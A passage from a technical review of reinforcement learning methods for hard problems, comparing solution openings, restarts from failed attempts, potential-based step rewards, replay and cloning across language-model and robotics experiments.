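| Outcome reward with solution openings (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Imitating the opening and a correct completion by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |

The model was trained on the hard problems, so the first two columns measure how well it learned them, not how well it generalises. Ordinary training made progress because the initial success rate was low but not zero. The openings made a much larger difference when Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easy problems. Accuracy on the hard problems was 2.2% without openings and 14.0% with them. They explain that training tends to improve performance on problems the model already solves, at the expense of those it doesn't.

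Practice with an opening helps the model when it has none because the model can learn the later steps first, which leaves only the early ones to find. On the lock, a learner that starts with five positions right needs at most 1,024 attempts to learn the rest. It then has to find only the first five, which takes at most another 1,024. Language models also often restate and recheck earlier steps, which gives them practice in states they might reach unaided. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat anything from the opening, it solved more problems with openings but fewer without them.

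### Restarts without demonstrations

Restarts can also help assign credit. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) restarts the model part-way through one of its own failed solutions. For each problem, the model makes four attempts from the beginning and four from the restart point. The second four share an opening, so training applies only to the tokens after it. The RRPO version of the method chooses the restart point at random, while the SRPO version has the model identify its first mistake and restarts just before it.

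Their theory quantifies the benefit of choosing states well. Let p be the share of visited states in which a better action would improve the expected return by at least some threshold. If an oracle can recognise these states, and little can be gained in the others, the number of sampled continuations needed falls by a factor of about 1/p². The guaranteed improvement per update rises by a factor of 1/(2p) once the constants are included. For p = 0.1, this is about 100 times fewer samples and five times the guaranteed improvement, though the oracle must still check about ten states for every one it accepts.

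On programming problems, the model chose a restart point before the first mistake only about half the time, as judged by the stronger model Claude Opus 4.5. When it did, at least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases, compared with 16.3% when the opening still contained the mistake.

SRPO learned the programming problems two to three times as fast as GRPO, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. In a separate experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on olympiad mathematics with SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks. But on new olympiad problems it scored 25.5%, compared with 25.0% for GRPO and 26.0% before training, so the gains elsewhere are hard to attribute to better mathematical reasoning.

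SRPO still requires the model to succeed sometimes after a restart. The opening steps of an expert demonstration can take the model further than it could get alone, which makes demonstrations more useful for exploration. A learner that already has both successes and failures can also derive a step reward from them. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a discriminator to tell successes from failures, proves that the resulting reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and reports faster learning than with a sparse reward, both in simulation and on real robots.

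### Direct comparisons with a step reward

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared potential-based shaping with a sparse reward on real robots, using the same learning settings and training time. Three insertion tasks used SERL, so the sparse version also used replay. After 30 minutes, the average success rate was 60.0% with shaping and 23.3% without it. On three other tasks, which started from a pretrained policy, the rates were 90.0% and 66.7%. Each figure covers three training runs per task, with 20 trials per run.

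However, the reward model was trained on more data. Nie and colleagues pretrained it on about 20,000 hours of robot and human video, then adapted it to each task with five successful and five flawed recordings. A fairer test would also put those ten recordings in the sparse learner's replay memory.

Nie and colleagues' simulations suggest that the flawed recordings matter. On four long tasks, average success over the whole of training was 14.9% with the sparse reward and 19.6% with a progress model trained on time order in successful runs, a small difference given the variation between runs. Average success rose to 36.7% when they also taught the model that certain moments in flawed runs represented lost or stalled progress. Two other learned rewards, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, did no better than the sparse reward on two of four larger groups of simulated tasks, although both were used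 as potentials.

The table puts the real insertion tasks beside earlier experiments that tested a step reward against another use of the same demonstrations.

| Experiment | Alternative | Result with the step reward | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, gridworlds | DQfD | Faster with 2 to 10 demonstrations, but not with 50 or 100 | Update rule |
| Guo and colleagues, peg insertion | Replay | Similar on the recorded shape, better on other shapes | None apparent |
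| Zhao and colleagues, simulated arm | Replay | Slower at first, much better on the longest task | None apparent |
| Deng and colleagues, mathematics | R3 | 0.3 points higher | Single steps instead of complete solutions |
| Nie and colleagues, real insertion | Replay | 60.0% instead of 23.3% | Extra recordings and video for the reward model |

The advantage over replay is clearest when the demonstrations leave much of the task uncovered, because they are few, the task is long or the situation has changed. The result for R3, the only restart method here, is too close to favour either approach. None of these experiments compares a state-based potential with a restart method using the same demonstrations in a simulator that can restore every state.

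### What the recordings allow

Replay and cloning need recorded actions or a reliable way to infer them, while restarts and state-based potentials can work from states alone. When a simulator can restore those states, restarts are hard to outperform, as the limit of 40 attempts on the lock illustrates. On a real robot, moving the arm back does not repair a broken part or refill a cup, so a potential may be more practical.

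An error in the recording affects each method differently. Suppose the sixth press in the only recording of the lock is wrong, so the recorded attempt earns nothing. Replay alone then has no reward to spread. Restarts after the sixth press can never succeed, so a schedule that moves the starting point back only after a success never leaves the last position.

Cloning would still keep the learner close to the right code, as would DQfD's margin loss or a similarity-based potential. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, a learner that otherwise follows the recording corrects the sixth press and keeps the other nine about once in 81 attempts. If the recording includes actions, the step reward has no advantage over cloning in this case.
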